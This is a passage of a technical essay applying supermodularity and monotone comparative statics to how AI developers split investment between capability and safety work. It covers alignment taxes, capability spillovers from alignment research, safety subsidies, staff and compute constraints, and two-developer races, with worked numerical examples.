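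Amodei wants a similar law that would block models above certain capability thresholds "without corresponding improvements in safety and security" (quoted in Lifland 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). He is also open to limits on the computing power used for AI research, but prefers the conditional rule because it gives companies a reason to build safer technology. A flat limit gives them no such reason, since safety work can't raise it. Lifland still finds the flat limit more promising. Anthropic is trialing a 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model for capability research, and this wait is also the same length however much the company spends on safety.

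Amodei and Lifland also differ on how much the six weeks matter. Amodei calls the delay very substantial because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland estimates that it postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, since other research continues. The cross effect depends on how much the delay sets the developer back, so Amodei's comparison with rivals is the relevant one, while Lifland's estimate bears on risk. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post raises the more basic doubt that Anthropic may have just finished pretraining some models and been about to move on to later stages of training anyway. If so, the condition hardly set the company back, and faster safety work would have gained it little.

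### Shared staff and computing power

Capability and safety work often need the same people and chips. If the developer's cost depends on the total, c(k + s), this part of the payoff is −c(k + s) and its cross effect is −c″(k + s). The cross effect is negative when the cost is convex, so that each extra unit costs more than the last. Hiring for safety then makes the next capability researcher more expensive. If the developer can buy as many chips as it wants at a fixed price, c″ is zero and sharing chips adds nothing to the cross effect. The effect is positive if each extra unit costs less than the last, for example because of bulk discounts.

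Anthropic's reorganization shows that people who build models can also work on safety, so hiring for one kind of work competes with hiring for the other. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the company moved dozens of technical employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, mostly from the teams responsible for pretraining, reinforcement learning and inference (running trained models). It is now moving more than 100 others. These moves don't establish whether capability and safety investment are complements or substitutes overall, because other parts of the payoff may outweigh the shortage of staff.

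Laboratories also use computing power to serve customers. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, divides a laboratory's computing power between capability research, safety research and customers, starting from shares of 50, 5 and 45 percent. Gan cites a company filing in which Anthropic describes its computing power as "a single, fungible pool" and says that demand has historically exceeded capacity. If k and s are the two research shares, the laboratory earns revenue R(1 − k − s) from the share left for customers. The cross effect of k and s on this revenue is R″(1 − k − s), which is negative if customers value each extra unit of computing power less than the one before.

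Serving customers produces the same kind of convex cost as a shortage of staff. Gan's baseline uses a square-root valuation of customer services, so cutting the customers' share from 45 to 25 percent raises the cost of taking the next unit from them by about a third. The laboratory can still increase both kinds of research by giving customers less, whereas a hard limit on k + s alone would also stop the choice set from being a lattice.

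### A proportional alignment tax

Safety work that makes a system less capable looks like an obvious source of substitution. Suppose each unit of safety investment removes a fraction t of the capability that k would otherwise provide, so that effective capability is

C = k(1 − ts).

Here t is the tax rate, not the subsidy, and ts is less than 1. If effective capability is worth V(C) to the developer, the marginal return to capability investment is (1 − ts)V′(C). Differentiating it with respect to s gives

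−tV′(C) − tCV″(C) = −tV′(C)(1 − r), where r = −CV″(C)/V′(C).

The number r is the percentage by which the value of an extra unit of capability falls when capability rises by 1 percent. The tax has two opposite effects on the return to k. Each unit of k provides less effective capability, which lowers the return. But the developer also has less capability overall, which makes an extra unit worth more if returns are diminishing. These effects cancel when r is 1. The investments are substitutes if r is below 1 and complements if it is above 1.

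The table shows what a developer gains by raising k from 1 to 2, with and without safety work that removes 20 percent of its capability.

| Value of capability, V(C) | r | Gain without safety work | Gain with safety work |
|---|---|---|---|
| √C | 0.5 | 0.41 | 0.37 |
| log C | 1 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 10 − 1/C | 2 | 0.50 | 0.63 |

In all three cases, the tax makes the developer worse off at any k. But in the last case, it also makes capability investment more worthwhile, because the developer is trying to recover capability that its customers badly need.

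A high r is plausible for a developer whose customers already have nearly all the capability they can use. Competition can make r negative. Suppose V(C) is the value of a prize times the chance of winning it, and the chance follows an S-shaped curve as capability rises. On the lower part of the curve, each extra unit of capability raises the chance by more than the last, so V″ is positive and r is negative. The tax then makes capability and safety investment stronger substitutes. Benchmark tests can estimate the tax rate, but r also depends on customers and rivals.

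The form of the tax also matters. If each unit of safety removes a fixed amount of capability, so that C = k − ts, the cross effect is −tV″(C). This is positive whenever returns to capability are diminishing, because the tax no longer reduces the capability gained from an extra unit of k. Armstrong and colleagues' model subtracts safety from capability in this way to calculate the race score. If alignment work adds capability instead, t is negative and the signs in both formulas reverse.

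### A payoff whose cross effect changes sign

Suppose a developer can win a prize of 6k, faces a chance of disaster of (k/12)e^(−s), and pays a shared cost of ½(k + s)² for staff and chips. Its payoff is

Π(k, s) = 6k[1 − (k/12)e^(−s)] − ½(k + s)².

The prize contributes ke^(−s) to the cross effect and the shared cost contributes −1, so the total is ke^(−s) − 1. The investments are complements when k is greater than e^s, meaning capability is high relative to safety, and substitutes when k is less than e^s. As safety investment grows, the remaining danger shrinks and so does the prize's contribution, while competition for staff and chips stays the same.

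If a government pays the developer a subsidy for each unit of safety investment, exactly one choice maximizes the developer's payoff at each subsidy rate.

| Subsidy per unit of s | Safety investment, s | Capability investment, k | Cross effect | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 3.36 | 1.24 | 18.7% |
| 1 | 0.67 | 3.52 | 0.81 | 15.1% |
| 2 | 0.94 | 3.64 | 0.42 | 11.8% |
| 3 | 1.25 | 3.69 | 0.05 | 8.8% |
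| 4 | 1.64 | 3.65 | −0.29 | 5.9% |
| 5 | 2.22 | 3.41 | −0.63 | 3.1% |

Capability investment rises until the subsidy reaches about 3.15 and then falls. Safety investment rises throughout, and disaster becomes less likely even while capability is rising.

An analyst who measured the cross effect before the subsidy began would correctly predict that a small subsidy raises capability investment by about 0.19 per unit of subsidy. Extrapolating to a subsidy of 5 would give capability investment of about 4.3, but the developer chooses 3.41, less than it chooses with a subsidy of 1.

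## Alignment work that also raises capability

Alignment work that makes a system more capable can turn capability and safety investment into substitutes, which breaks the condition that the standard theorems need. This happens when capability has diminishing returns, because a developer that gets capability from its alignment work then has less reason to buy more. A safety subsidy then reduces k, the developer's direct spending on capability, but it can still raise C, the developer's effective capability, if the alignment work adds more capability than the spending cut removes.

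### Spillovers and cross effects

The capability spillover is the amount by which a unit of safety investment raises effective capability. Suppose a developer would earn 10 from one unit of effective capability, 16 from two and 19 from three, and it has bought one unit. Alignment work that adds a second unit raises its earnings by 6, but reduces the extra earnings from buying another unit from 6 to 3. This reduction makes the cross effect negative even though the spillover is positive.

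Even with the same spillover, the result depends on how earnings grow with each unit. If three units earned 22 instead of 19, another unit would add 6 with or without the alignment work, and the cross effect would be zero. If three units earned 25, another unit would add 6 without the alignment work and 9 with it, so the investments would be complements.

For smooth payoffs, let C = k + bs, where b is the spillover. This reverses the sign of an alignment tax that removes a fixed amount of capability per unit of safety investment. If effective capability is again worth V(C) to the developer, the spillover's contribution to the cross effect is therefore

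bV″(C).

When safety work also raises capability, this spillover makes safety and capability investment substitutes if returns to capability diminish, and complements if they increase. The two can also be complements without any spillover, for instance when safety work protects a prize that grows with capability.

Cooper and John (1988), in *Coordinating Coordination Failures in Keynesian Models*, draw the same distinction between different people's choices. They call it a spillover when one person's action changes another's payoff, and treat strategic complementarity as a separate property. In one of their examples, people put effort into producing a shared good. Everyone gains when the others work harder, but someone who already consumes more of the good gains less from producing another unit. Their algebra also works for two choices by one developer. If effective capability is any smooth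 function f(k, s), the cross effect on V is

V′(C) f_ks + V″(C) f_k f_s,

where subscripts mark derivatives. The first term is positive if safety work makes capability investment more productive. The second is the spillover, f_s, multiplied by f_k and by V″(C), which is negative when returns diminish. Adding bs to k makes f_ks zero, so only the second term is left.

Diminishing returns can arise in research as well as in the market. In some scenarios of Gan's model of how a laboratory uses its computing power, each unit used for safety research counts as 0.2 units used for capability research, and the speed of research grows with the square root of the total. If capability research keeps 50 percent of the computing power while safety research rises from 5 to 14.5 percent, the effective total rises from 51 to 52.9 percent. Research runs about 1.8 percent faster, and the next unit of capability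 research adds about 1.8 percent less speed than before. Both effects are small because Gan assumes a small spillover.

Increasing returns are most plausible in a race for one large prize. Suppose each unit of effective capability triples a developer's odds of winning, so that successive units raise a 10 percent chance to 25, 50, 75 and 90 percent. For a developer at 10 percent, buying a unit adds 15 percentage points. If alignment work has already raised its chance to 25 percent, buying a unit adds 25 points, so the two investments are complements. For a developer at 50 percent, the same alignment work reduces what buying a unit adds from 25 points to 15, so the investments are substitutes.

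The spillover therefore makes the investments complements for a developer that is far behind and substitutes for the leader. Gan's race model uses a contest of this kind, called a logit contest, to award its prize, although the laboratories compete on arrival dates instead of capability. If three laboratories are level, each has a one-in-three chance of winning, which is in the range where returns increase. But the prize is only part of a developer's payoff, and ordinary sales may have diminishing returns.

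### A quadratic model

A payoff with diminishing returns shows how large a spillover has to be to break the condition. Let

u = aC − (h/2)C² + mCs − k²/2 − s²/2 + ts, with C = k + bs.

Here a is the value of the first unit of effective capability, and h is the rate at which the value of further units falls. The term mCs covers any other way that capability and safety make each other more valuable, such as safeguards that let a developer release a stronger model. With costs of k²/2 and s²/2, each unit of investment costs more than the one before. The government pays a subsidy of t per unit of safety investment.

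The marginal return to capability investment is a − hC + ms − k. Another unit of safety investment raises C by b, which lowers this return by hb, and it also raises the return directly by m. The cross effect is therefore

m − hb.

The expression is negative, and the condition fails, once the spillover b exceeds m/h. The condition still holds with a small spillover if m, the complementarity from other sources, is large enough. If m is zero, any positive spillover breaks the condition.

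Let a = 1, h = 1, m = 0.2 and b = 0.5. The condition fails for spillovers above 0.2, so it fails here, and the cross effect is −0.3. The other second derivatives are

u_kk = −(1 + h) = −2 and u_ss = −(1 + hb² − 2mb) = −1.05,

so D = 2 × 1.05 − 0.3² = 2.01. The formulas for a safety subsidy then give

dk/dt = −0.3/2.01 = −0.149,

ds/dt = 2/2.01 = 0.995,

dC/dt = −0.149 + 0.5 × 0.995 = 0.348.

Because the payoff is quadratic, these rates stay the same as the subsidy grows.

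| | No subsidy | Subsidy of 0.5 | Change per unit of subsidy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability investment, k | 0.448 | 0.373 | −0.149 |
| Safety investment, s | 0.348 | 0.846 | +0.995 |
| Capability added by safety work, bs | 0.174 | 0.423 | +0.498 |
| Effective capability, C | 0.622 | 0.796 | +0.348 |

A subsidy of 0.5 lowers capability investment by 17 percent and raises effective capability by 28 percent. For each extra unit of safety investment, the developer gains 0.5 units of capability from the spillover and cuts its own capability investment by only 0.15. It doesn't cut more because each unit it gives up costs less than the last, so the remaining units are still worth buying. The change in the probability of disaster depends on the effects of both the extra capability and the extra safety.

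The table below shows how the responses change with b when the other numbers stay the same. A negative b is an alignment tax.

| Spillover, b | Cross effect of k and s | Change in k | Change in s | Change in C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.7 | +0.290 | +0.830 | −0.124 |
| 0 | 0.2 | +0.102 | +1.020 | +0.102 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 0 | +1.042 | +0.208 |
| 0.5 | −0.3 | −0.149 | +0.995 | +0.348 |
| 1 | −0.8 | −0.313 | +0.781 | +0.469 |

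All changes are per unit of subsidy. When b is −0.5, the developer does no safety work until the subsidy reaches 0.15, so that row applies only above 0.15.

In the first row, the subsidy raises capability investment but lowers effective capability, because the developer replaces only part of the capability that the safety work removes. With b at 0.5, the subsidy lowers capability investment but raises effective capability. Jensen and colleagues describe reducing the safety tax as an active area of research. If that research turns the tax into a gain, a safety subsidy that used to raise spending on capability could start to lower it while making the resulting systems more powerful. A government that tracked only developers' chip purchases would be wrong in both cases about whether effective capability had risen or fallen.

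### Effective capability as the developer's choice

We can describe the same developer as choosing C and s, and then buying whatever capability investment it needs to reach C. That amount is k = C − bs. Substituting it into the payoff gives

u = aC − (h/2)C² + mCs − (C − bs)²/2 − s²/2 + ts.

The cross effect of C and s is m + b, or 0.7 with the numbers above. If m is not negative, any positive spillover makes the cross effect positive. The developer can't spend a negative amount on capability, so C must be at least bs, but the permitted pairs of C and s still form a lattice. By Topkis's theorem, a safety subsidy therefore never lowers C or s.

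The spillover now favours complementarity because it saves a developer more money when its target for C is higher. Each unit of safety investment reduces the capability investment needed to reach the target by b units, and those units are more expensive at a higher target because the developer is buying more capability.

Both descriptions give the same answer. The determinant D is 2.01 in either case, and dC/dt = 0.7/2.01 = 0.348. What changes is the meaning of "everything else stays the same". In the first description, safety investment rises while k stays fixed, so C rises. In the second, it rises while C stays fixed, so k falls by b. For any smooth payoff Π, the two cross effects are related by

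Π_Cs = Π_ks − bΠ_kk,

where Π_Cs is the cross effect of C and s, and the derivatives on the right are those in k and s. In the example, this is −0.3 + 0.5 × 2 = 0.7. If returns to capability investment diminish, Π_kk is negative, and a positive spillover makes the cross effect of C and s larger than that of k and s.

The split between direct and indirect effects that Amir and Rietzke suggest also depends on whether the developer's choice is described in terms of k or C. A unit of subsidy raises safety investment by 0.952 if k is held fixed and by 0.8 if C is held fixed. When the developer can adjust everything, the increase is 0.995 under either description.

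The spillover's contribution to the cross effect of C and s depends on the quadratic cost of capability investment. For a general cost c(k), the spillover contributes bc″(k) to that cross effect and bV″(C) to the cross effect of k and s. If a developer can buy any number of chips at a fixed price, c″ = 0 and the first contribution is zero. Suppose such a developer wants 10 units of effective capability, gets 2 from its alignment work and buys the other 8. If a subsidy leads it to do more alignment work, which now provides 3 units, and there is no other source of complementarity, it buys 7 and effective capability stays at 10.

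Scarce staff or chips prevent this full offset because they make the marginal cost of capability investment rise as the developer invests more (c″ > 0). Cutting that investment lowers its marginal cost, so the developer cuts less than a full offset would require and ends up with more effective capability than before. With bulk discounts, marginal cost falls as investment grows (c″ < 0), and effective capability can fall.

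### Relabelling an axis and mixing two axes

The sign of a cross effect doesn't depend on the units used for either investment. A developer could measure safety investment in dollars, hours of work or the logarithm of either, and use a different scale for capability investment. As long as each scale preserves the order from less to more, the join and meet of any two choices stay the same, so the test for supermodularity compares the same four payoffs. In smooth models, replacing s with an increasing function σ(s) multiplies the cross effect by ds/dσ, which is positive.

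*Submodular Functions* (2015) states that a submodular function, the mirror image of a supermodular one, stays submodular under any strictly increasing change to each variable separately. The result doesn't require smooth functions or continuous choices. *Discrete and Continuous Difference of Submodular Minimization* (2025) uses it to replace any finite set of levels with whole numbers. For example, a developer choosing among clusters of 10,000, 50,000 and 200,000 chips could label them 0, 1 and 2 without affecting whether its payoff is supermodular.

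Replacing k with C = k + bs mixes the two axes, which changes how choices are ranked. In the quadratic model, a subsidy of 0.5 moves (k, s) from (0.448, 0.348) to (0.373, 0.846). The product order doesn't rank these two choices, because k falls while s rises. In (C, s), the same move is from (0.622, 0.348) to (0.796, 0.846), so the second choice ranks above the first. Supermodularity restricts only unranked pairs, so the test now compares different sets of choices.

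*Efficient Algorithms for Non-convex Isotonic Regression through Submodular Optimization* (2017) gives two standard examples of submodular functions, which correspond to the two signs in the quadratic model. The first is a concave function of a positive combination of variables. The value V(k + bs) has this form when returns to capability diminish, so it makes k and s substitutes. The second is a convex function of the difference between two variables. The cost (C − bs)²/2 has this form if we treat bs as a single variable. The developer subtracts this cost from its payoff, which reverses the sign and makes C and s complements.

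Concavity, by contrast, survives linear changes that mix the axes, so the developer's payoff is concave in both descriptions and has a single best choice in each. But it can fail when we relabel one axis. The function −k² is concave in k and stays concave when written as −e^(2x), where x is the logarithm of k, but a different relabelling can make it non-concave.

If k and s are complements and returns to k diminish, a positive additive spillover makes C and s complements too. This is because a rectangle in (C, s) becomes a slanted parallelogram in (k, s), and *Comparative Statics with Concave and Supermodular Functions* (Quah, 2003) shows that a payoff that is supermodular and concave in each choice satisfies a similar inequality over such parallelograms. The reverse implication need not hold, as the quadratic model shows.

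Accounting rules can also mix safety investment with capability investment. Suppose one analyst counts all alignment work as safety investment, while another counts half of each unit as capability investment because it adds half a unit of capability. The second analyst's capability total is k + 0.5s, the same as C in the example. When a subsidy begins, the first analyst reports a fall in capability investment and the second reports a rise for the same developer. Such disagreements are possible with real accounts. Gan notes that Anthropic's estimate of the safety share of its research computing power, about 6 percent, relies on best-effort labels for a single week.

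### Choosing the coordinates

Quah gives three conditions for a useful ordering of choices. The ordering must express the comparison the analyst cares about, it must make supermodularity a reasonable assumption, and it must rank the sets of options being compared.

The first condition rules out coordinates chosen only because they make the theorem work. In the quadratic model, k + βs and s are complements for any weight β above 0.15, since their cross effect is −0.3 + 2β. A safety subsidy would therefore raise k + 0.2s, which doesn't measure anything of interest, as well as k + 0.5s, which is effective capability, C. An analyst who wants to know how powerful the developer's systems will become should use (C, s). An analyst studying chip purchases or the hiring of capability researchers should use k, because results about C don't establish how k changes.

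Effective capability, C, is harder to use as a choice variable when a policy acts on capability investment, k. Suppose a government pays p for each unit of k. Since k = C − bs, where s is safety investment, the payment equals pC − pbs. This rises with C and falls with s, so the developer's payoff has increasing differences in p and C but not in p and s. A payment of t per unit of safety investment avoids this problem because it equals ts whether the model is written in terms of k or C.

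A cap on capability investment fails Quah's last condition in (C, s). Suppose b is 0.5 and a government raises the cap on k from 1 to 2. The old cap permits (k, s) = (1, 1), where C = 1.5, and the new cap permits (2, 0), where C = 2. The meet of these two choices in (C, s) is (1.5, 0). Reaching it takes 1.5 units of capability investment, which is more than the old cap allows, so the set of options hasn't moved up in the strong set order. The set does move up in (k, s), but the payoff isn't supermodular in (k, s) when b exceeds m/h. A minimum level of safety investment avoids this problem because raising it moves the set of options up in both descriptions.

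### Spillovers that multiply capability work

Some alignment work may make capability investment itself more productive. If a developer uses AI systems to write research code, for example, getting those systems to follow instructions more reliably could let each researcher and each chip accomplish more. We can write this as

C = k(1 + gs),

where g is the proportional gain in productivity from each unit of safety investment. This is the formula for a proportional alignment tax with the sign reversed. The contribution to the cross effect is

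gV′(C) + gCV″(C) = gV′(C)(1 − r),

where r again measures how quickly returns to capability diminish. The first term is positive and doesn't appear when the spillover is additive. It is large enough to make the investments complements when r is below 1.

The next table adds both kinds of spillover to the quadratic model, keeping a, h and m the same. It shows the responses to introducing a small subsidy where there was none.

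| Effective capability | Cross effect of k and s | Change in k | Change in s | Change in C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C = k + 0.5s | −0.30 | −0.149 | +0.995 | +0.348 |
| C = k(1 + s) | −0.03 | −0.011 | +0.946 | +0.470 |
| C = k(1 + 0.5s) | +0.17 | +0.077 | +1.051 | +0.360 |

The first two cases have nearly the same spillover. Without a subsidy, the developer in the second case chooses k = 0.51, so another unit of safety investment adds about 0.51 units of capability, compared with 0.5 in the first case. But the cross effect in the second case is only a tenth as large, and a subsidy barely changes capability investment. In the third case, the spillover is about half as large and the cross effect is positive, so the subsidy raises capability investment. Measuring how much capability the alignment work adds would not reveal these differences.

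When the developer buys capability investment at a fixed price p, an additive spillover leaves effective capability unchanged unless there is another source of complementarity. A multiplicative spillover lowers the price of effective capability to p/(1 + gs), so the developer wants more of it. Suppose alignment work raises the productivity of capability investment by 10 percent. If V(C) is √C, for which r is 0.5, effective capability rises by 21 percent and capability investment by 10 percent. If V(C) is 10 − 1/C, for which r is 2, effective capability rises by about 5 percent while capability investment falls by about 5 percent.

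A developer could tell the two forms apart by applying the same alignment work to models that differ only in capability investment. An additive spillover would raise C by the same amount in every model, while a multiplicative one would raise it more in models that had received more investment. The test requires measuring C on the same scale as in V(C). Benchmark scores may not do this, because equal score gains at different levels can represent unequal gains in effective capability. Researchers disagree about how large the spillovers from RLHF have been.

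## What can be concluded when the condition fails

The standard theorem doesn't apply when capability investment and safety investment are substitutes. Whatever the cross effect between them, we can still predict that a subsidy paid only on safety investment will never lower that investment.

To see why, suppose the developer's best choice is (k, s) at a subsidy of t per unit and (k', s') at a higher subsidy t'. At its own subsidy rate, each choice does at least as well as the other:

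Π(k, s) + ts ≥ Π(k', s') + ts',

Π(k', s') + t's' ≥ Π(k, s) + t's.

Adding the two inequalities and cancelling the Π terms leaves (t' − t)(s' − s) ≥ 0, so s' is at least as large as s. This holds for any payoff, as long as the developer has the same options at both rates. Predicting k takes more information, because the subsidy affects k only through the cross effect.

### Measuring capability investment downwards

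If k and s are substitutes everywhere, an analyst can replace k with −k. This reverses the order on capability investment, so a choice now ranks higher if it has less capability investment, more safety investment, or both. The cross effect becomes −∂²Π/∂k∂s, which is positive. The subsidy payment, ts, doesn't involve k, so it still satisfies increasing differences. Topkis's theorem then applies to −k and s, so a safety subsidy never lowers s or raises k.

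The earlier developer's payoff is 0 with neither investment, 3 with capability alone, 2 with safety alone and 1 with both. In the new order, capability alone is the lowest choice and safety alone is the highest, so they are the meet and join of "neither" and "both". Supermodularity now requires 3 + 2 to be at least 0 + 1, which is true. A payment of 2 for safety changes the payoffs to 0, 3, 4 and 3, and the developer switches from capability alone to safety alone, as the theorem predicts.

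The developer's options must also form a lattice in the new order. A rectangular set of options still does, but the set permitted by a rule that allows more capability investment only at higher safety levels may not. Suppose the rule permits (k, s) = (1, 1) and (3, 2). Their meet in the new order combines the larger k with the smaller s, giving (3, 1), which the rule forbids.

### Policies that work against the cross effect

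Reversing the order on capability works for policies that encourage safety or discourage capability. A policy that pays for both investments raises the return to safety, s, but lowers the return to reduced capability, −k, so increasing differences fails. With complements, increasing differences fails when a policy encourages one investment and discourages the other.

| Policy | Substitutes | Complements |
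|---|---|---|
| Pays for safety only | s rises, k falls | Both rise |
| Pays for both | Depends on the sizes | Both rise |
| Pays for safety, charges for capability | s rises, k falls | Depends on the sizes |

As in the theorem, "rises" and "falls" here include staying the same.

In the earlier smooth example with substitutes, where u_kk and u_ss are −4 and the cross effect is −2, equal payments per unit raise both investments. Capability investment falls if safety earns more than twice as much per unit as capability, and safety investment falls if capability earns more than twice as much per unit as safety. The two investments can't both fall. If the payments are a·t per unit of k and b·t per unit of s, the argument from the two inequalities shows that ak + bs never falls as t rises.

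### A cross effect that changes sign

Reversing the order of one variable changes the sign of the cross effect everywhere, so a cross effect that is positive in one place and negative in another will still have mixed signs.

The analyst can sometimes avoid the problem by considering only a rectangle that contains the best choices under both policies, since removing options the developer wouldn't choose doesn't change its choice. In the earlier example with a prize and a shared cost, the cross effect is positive throughout the rectangle between the best choices at subsidies of 0 and 2, so capability investment k must rise. It is negative throughout the rectangle between the best choices at 4 and 5, so k must fall. This method doesn't work for comparing 0 with 5, because the cross effect doesn't keep the same sign throughout that rectangle. As the subsidy increases from 0 to 5, k first rises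 and then falls, and the analyst has to calculate both choices to find that it ends slightly higher than it began.

### Capability, safety and deployment

Adding a third choice can make every reversal fail, even if no cross effect changes sign. Let d be the scale of deployment, such as the number of customers a developer serves. Capability and safety investment are substitutes because they compete for staff. Each complements deployment, since a more capable model earns more per customer and a safer one causes fewer accidents per customer.

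Reversing either k or s makes k and s complements, but it also makes the reversed variable and d substitutes. Reversing d makes it a substitute for both k and s, which remain substitutes for each other.

A short proof covers every combination. Write σ_ks, σ_kd and σ_sd for the signs of the three cross effects, here −1, +1 and +1. Let r_k be −1 if we reverse k and +1 if we don't, and define r_s and r_d in the same way. The new sign for k and s is r_k r_s σ_ks, so it stays the same only if we reverse both or neither. Nakashima, Yamauchi and colleagues (2017), in *Finding Submodularity Hidden in Symmetric Difference*, prove this step for functions of on-or-off choices, without calculus. Multiplying the three new signs together gives

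(r_k r_s r_d)² σ_ks σ_kd σ_sd = σ_ks σ_kd σ_sd = −1.

If all three pairs were complements, the product would be +1. No reversal can achieve that.

The same calculation shows when reversing choices can remove the substitutes from a set of three. If two pairs are substitutes, reversing the choice they share makes all three pairs complements. If one pair or all three are substitutes, no combination of reversals can do this.

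A quadratic payoff shows how much the signs leave open. Let the terms with more than one choice, or with a square, be

−½(k² + s² + d²) − αks + βkd + γsd,

where α, β and γ are positive and small enough for the developer to have a single best choice. A subsidy for safety changes k in proportion to βγ − α and d in proportion to γ − αβ. The table gives the changes per unit of subsidy.

| α | β | γ | Change in s | Change in k | Change in d |
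|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.3 | +1.12 | −0.13 | +0.29 |
| 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.6 | +1.67 | +0.42 | +1.25 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.2 | +1.67 | −1.25 | −0.42 |

In the second row, safer models lead the developer to serve many more customers, which raises the value of capability investment by more than competition for staff lowers it. In the third, the loss of capability is so large that the developer serves fewer customers despite the extra safety. The signs rule out a rise in capability investment alongside a fall in deployment, because only growth in deployment pushes capability investment up.

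An analyst who needs to predict only k and s can assume that the developer chooses the best d for each pair. The remaining two-choice problem has cross effect βγ − α. The condition holds after reversing k if this is negative, and without any reversal if it is positive. So whether capability and safety investment are complements can depend on whether the developer has had time to change the scale of its business.

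### Comparing two regimes

A government choosing between two policies needs to know how the developer would respond to those two, not to every policy in between. Amir and Rietzke show that this comparison is possible even if the developer's payoff doesn't meet the complementarity condition under either policy, as long as some payoff lying between the two meets it.

Let f₀ and f₁ be the developer's payoffs under two regimes. A third payoff, f_c, lies between them if every move to a higher pair that improves f₀ also improves f_c, and every such move that improves f_c also improves f₁. If f_c is quasisupermodular and the developer's options are the same under all three payoffs, the best choices under f₁ are at least as high in the strong set order as those under f₀, with those under f_c in between. This also holds when the options differ, as long as they move up in the strong set order along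 with the payoffs.

The proof resembles that of Topkis's theorem. Let x₀ be a best choice under f₀ and x₁ a best choice under f₁.

- Under f₀, x₀ is at least as good as the meet of x₀ and x₁.
- Since x₀ is higher than or equal to the meet, it is also at least as good as the meet under f_c.
- By quasisupermodularity, the join is at least as good as x₁ under f_c.
- Since the join is higher than or equal to x₁, it is also at least as good as x₁ under f₁. As x₁ is a best choice there, the join must be one too.

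If the meet were strictly worse than x₀ under f₀, every step would hold strictly, and the join would be strictly better than x₁ under f₁. That is impossible, so the meet is a best choice under f₀. Only the third step uses complementarity between k and s, and only for f_c.

For smooth payoffs, it is enough to find a supermodular f_c whose marginal returns to k and to s are always at least those under f₀ and at most those under f₁. f_c doesn't have to describe a real policy, but the payoff with no policy is often a convenient choice. Amir and Rietzke consider a payoff F + tf, where f rises with both choices and t is negative under a tax and positive under a subsidy. They apply this set-up to a polluting monopolist. With no policy, t = 0 and the payoff is F. If F is quasisupermodular, both choices are at least as high under the subsidy as under the tax, whatever cross effect f has.

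This is useful when the policy itself creates substitution. Suppose a government pays half of a developer's spending on capability and safety, up to a fixed total. Near the ceiling, extra safety spending uses up grant money that would have supported capability spending, so the grant adds a negative cross effect and may break supermodularity. If the investments are complements without the grant, the developer still invests at least as much in each with the grant as without it, because the grant never lowers the marginal return to either.

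The theorem can also show that neither investment falls in some cases where the two are substitutes from the start. Let k and s each run from 0 to 1, with marginal returns of 1 − 2k − s and 1 − 2s − k. Without a policy, the developer chooses 1/3 of each. Each investment can lower the marginal return to the other by at most 1. If a government pays at least 1 per unit for each, a payoff with marginal returns of 1 − 2k and 1 − 2s lies between the developer's payoffs with and without the policy. Its cross effect is zero, so neither investment can fall. With payments of 1 for capability and 2 for safety, for example, k rises to 0.5 and s to 1. With payments of 0.2 for capability and 1 for safety, the capability payment is too small for this argument, and k falls to about 0.13.

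No such payoff exists when the subsidy is for safety alone. The subsidy doesn't change the marginal return to k, so f_c would need exactly the same marginal return to k as the original payoff, and therefore the same cross effect.

The theorem compares the developer's investments only under the initial and final policy regimes. As a policy moves gradually from one regime to the other, these investments may fall for part of the way and then recover.

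### Results without lattices

Some newer theorems drop the requirement that the options form a lattice, but most still require some form of complementarity. Che, Kim and Kojima (2019), in *Monotone Comparative Statics without Lattices*, allow two choices to have several minimal upper bounds instead of a single join. Suppose a developer has six plans to choose from: (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1), (2, 1), (1, 2) and (3, 3). Both (2, 1) and (1, 2) are minimal upper bounds of (1, 0) and (0, 1), so the plans don't form a lattice. The paper extends Milgrom and Shannon's theorem to such sets, using a version of quasisupermodularity that applies to every minimal upper bound and every maximal lower bound. This condition is still necessary as well as sufficient, so the extension doesn't help with substitutes.

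Sabarwal (2025), in *Order nearest comparative statics of equilibria*, also works without lattices, but studies equilibria. The theorems establish when an equilibrium before a change has a unique nearest higher equilibrium after it. They take each participant's behaviour as given, so an analyst must show separately that best choices move upwards.

Galichon, Hsieh and Sylvestre (2023) start from substitution in *Monotone Comparative Statics under Dual Submodularity*. They consider a producer with a convex cost of supplying several goods. They compare two production plans by moving some of one good from the plan with more of it to the other, and moving other goods back to compensate if necessary, rather than by taking meets and joins. If such an exchange is always possible without raising the total cost of the two plans, a higher price for one good weakly reduces the supply of the others. The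 exchange condition holds exactly when the producer's maximum profit is submodular in prices.

Their result covers some cases in which reversing variables cannot make every pair complements. In the quadratic example, suppose k, s and d are all substitutes for one another, with every cross effect equal to −0.3. The product of the three signs is negative, so no reversal makes them all positive, but the maximum profit is submodular, and a unit of safety subsidy lowers k and d by about 0.27 each. Three pairs of substitutes don't guarantee this outcome, though. If the cross effect of k and s is −0.2 and the other two are −0.6, the subsidy raises k by 0.42, because safety investment reduces deployment, which raises the return to capability investment.

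In *Monotone Comparative Statics for Equilibrium Problems*, Galichon, Samuelson and Vernet (2022) extend the use of substitutes to markets where supply doesn't come from one firm's maximization. They find conditions under which the prices that support a higher set of quantities are also higher. They still assume that the possible prices form a lattice.

### Two developers in a race

In a race, a reversal has to make every pair of choices complements, including pairs that belong to different developers. Vives and Vravosinos describe an easy two-player case in which each player's own choices are complements, but a rise in either player's choices lowers the return to the other's. Reversing all of one player's choices then makes the game supermodular. That player's own choices remain complements because both choices in each pair change direction. When k and s are substitutes within each developer,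 we have to reverse only one of them, which affects the relations with the rival differently.

Suppose developers A and B have the same payoff function, in which capability investment k and safety investment s are substitutes. Each earns more from capability investment when the other invests more in capability, because falling behind is costly. If we reverse k for A alone, A's two investments become complements, but A's reversed k becomes a substitute for B's k, so we have to reverse k for both developers.

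That works only if a stronger rival makes a developer's own safety work less worthwhile, for instance because the work delays release. The reversal then makes this effect positive too, so the game is supermodular. At the highest and lowest equilibria in the new order, a subsidy for A's safety investment raises both developers' safety investment and lowers their capability investment.

But a stronger rival could make safety work more worthwhile if customers care more about which system is safer when they can choose between two capable ones. Then k_A and s_A are substitutes, and each complements k_B. The signs follow the earlier pattern, with the rival's capability in place of deployment, so no reversal makes the game supermodular.

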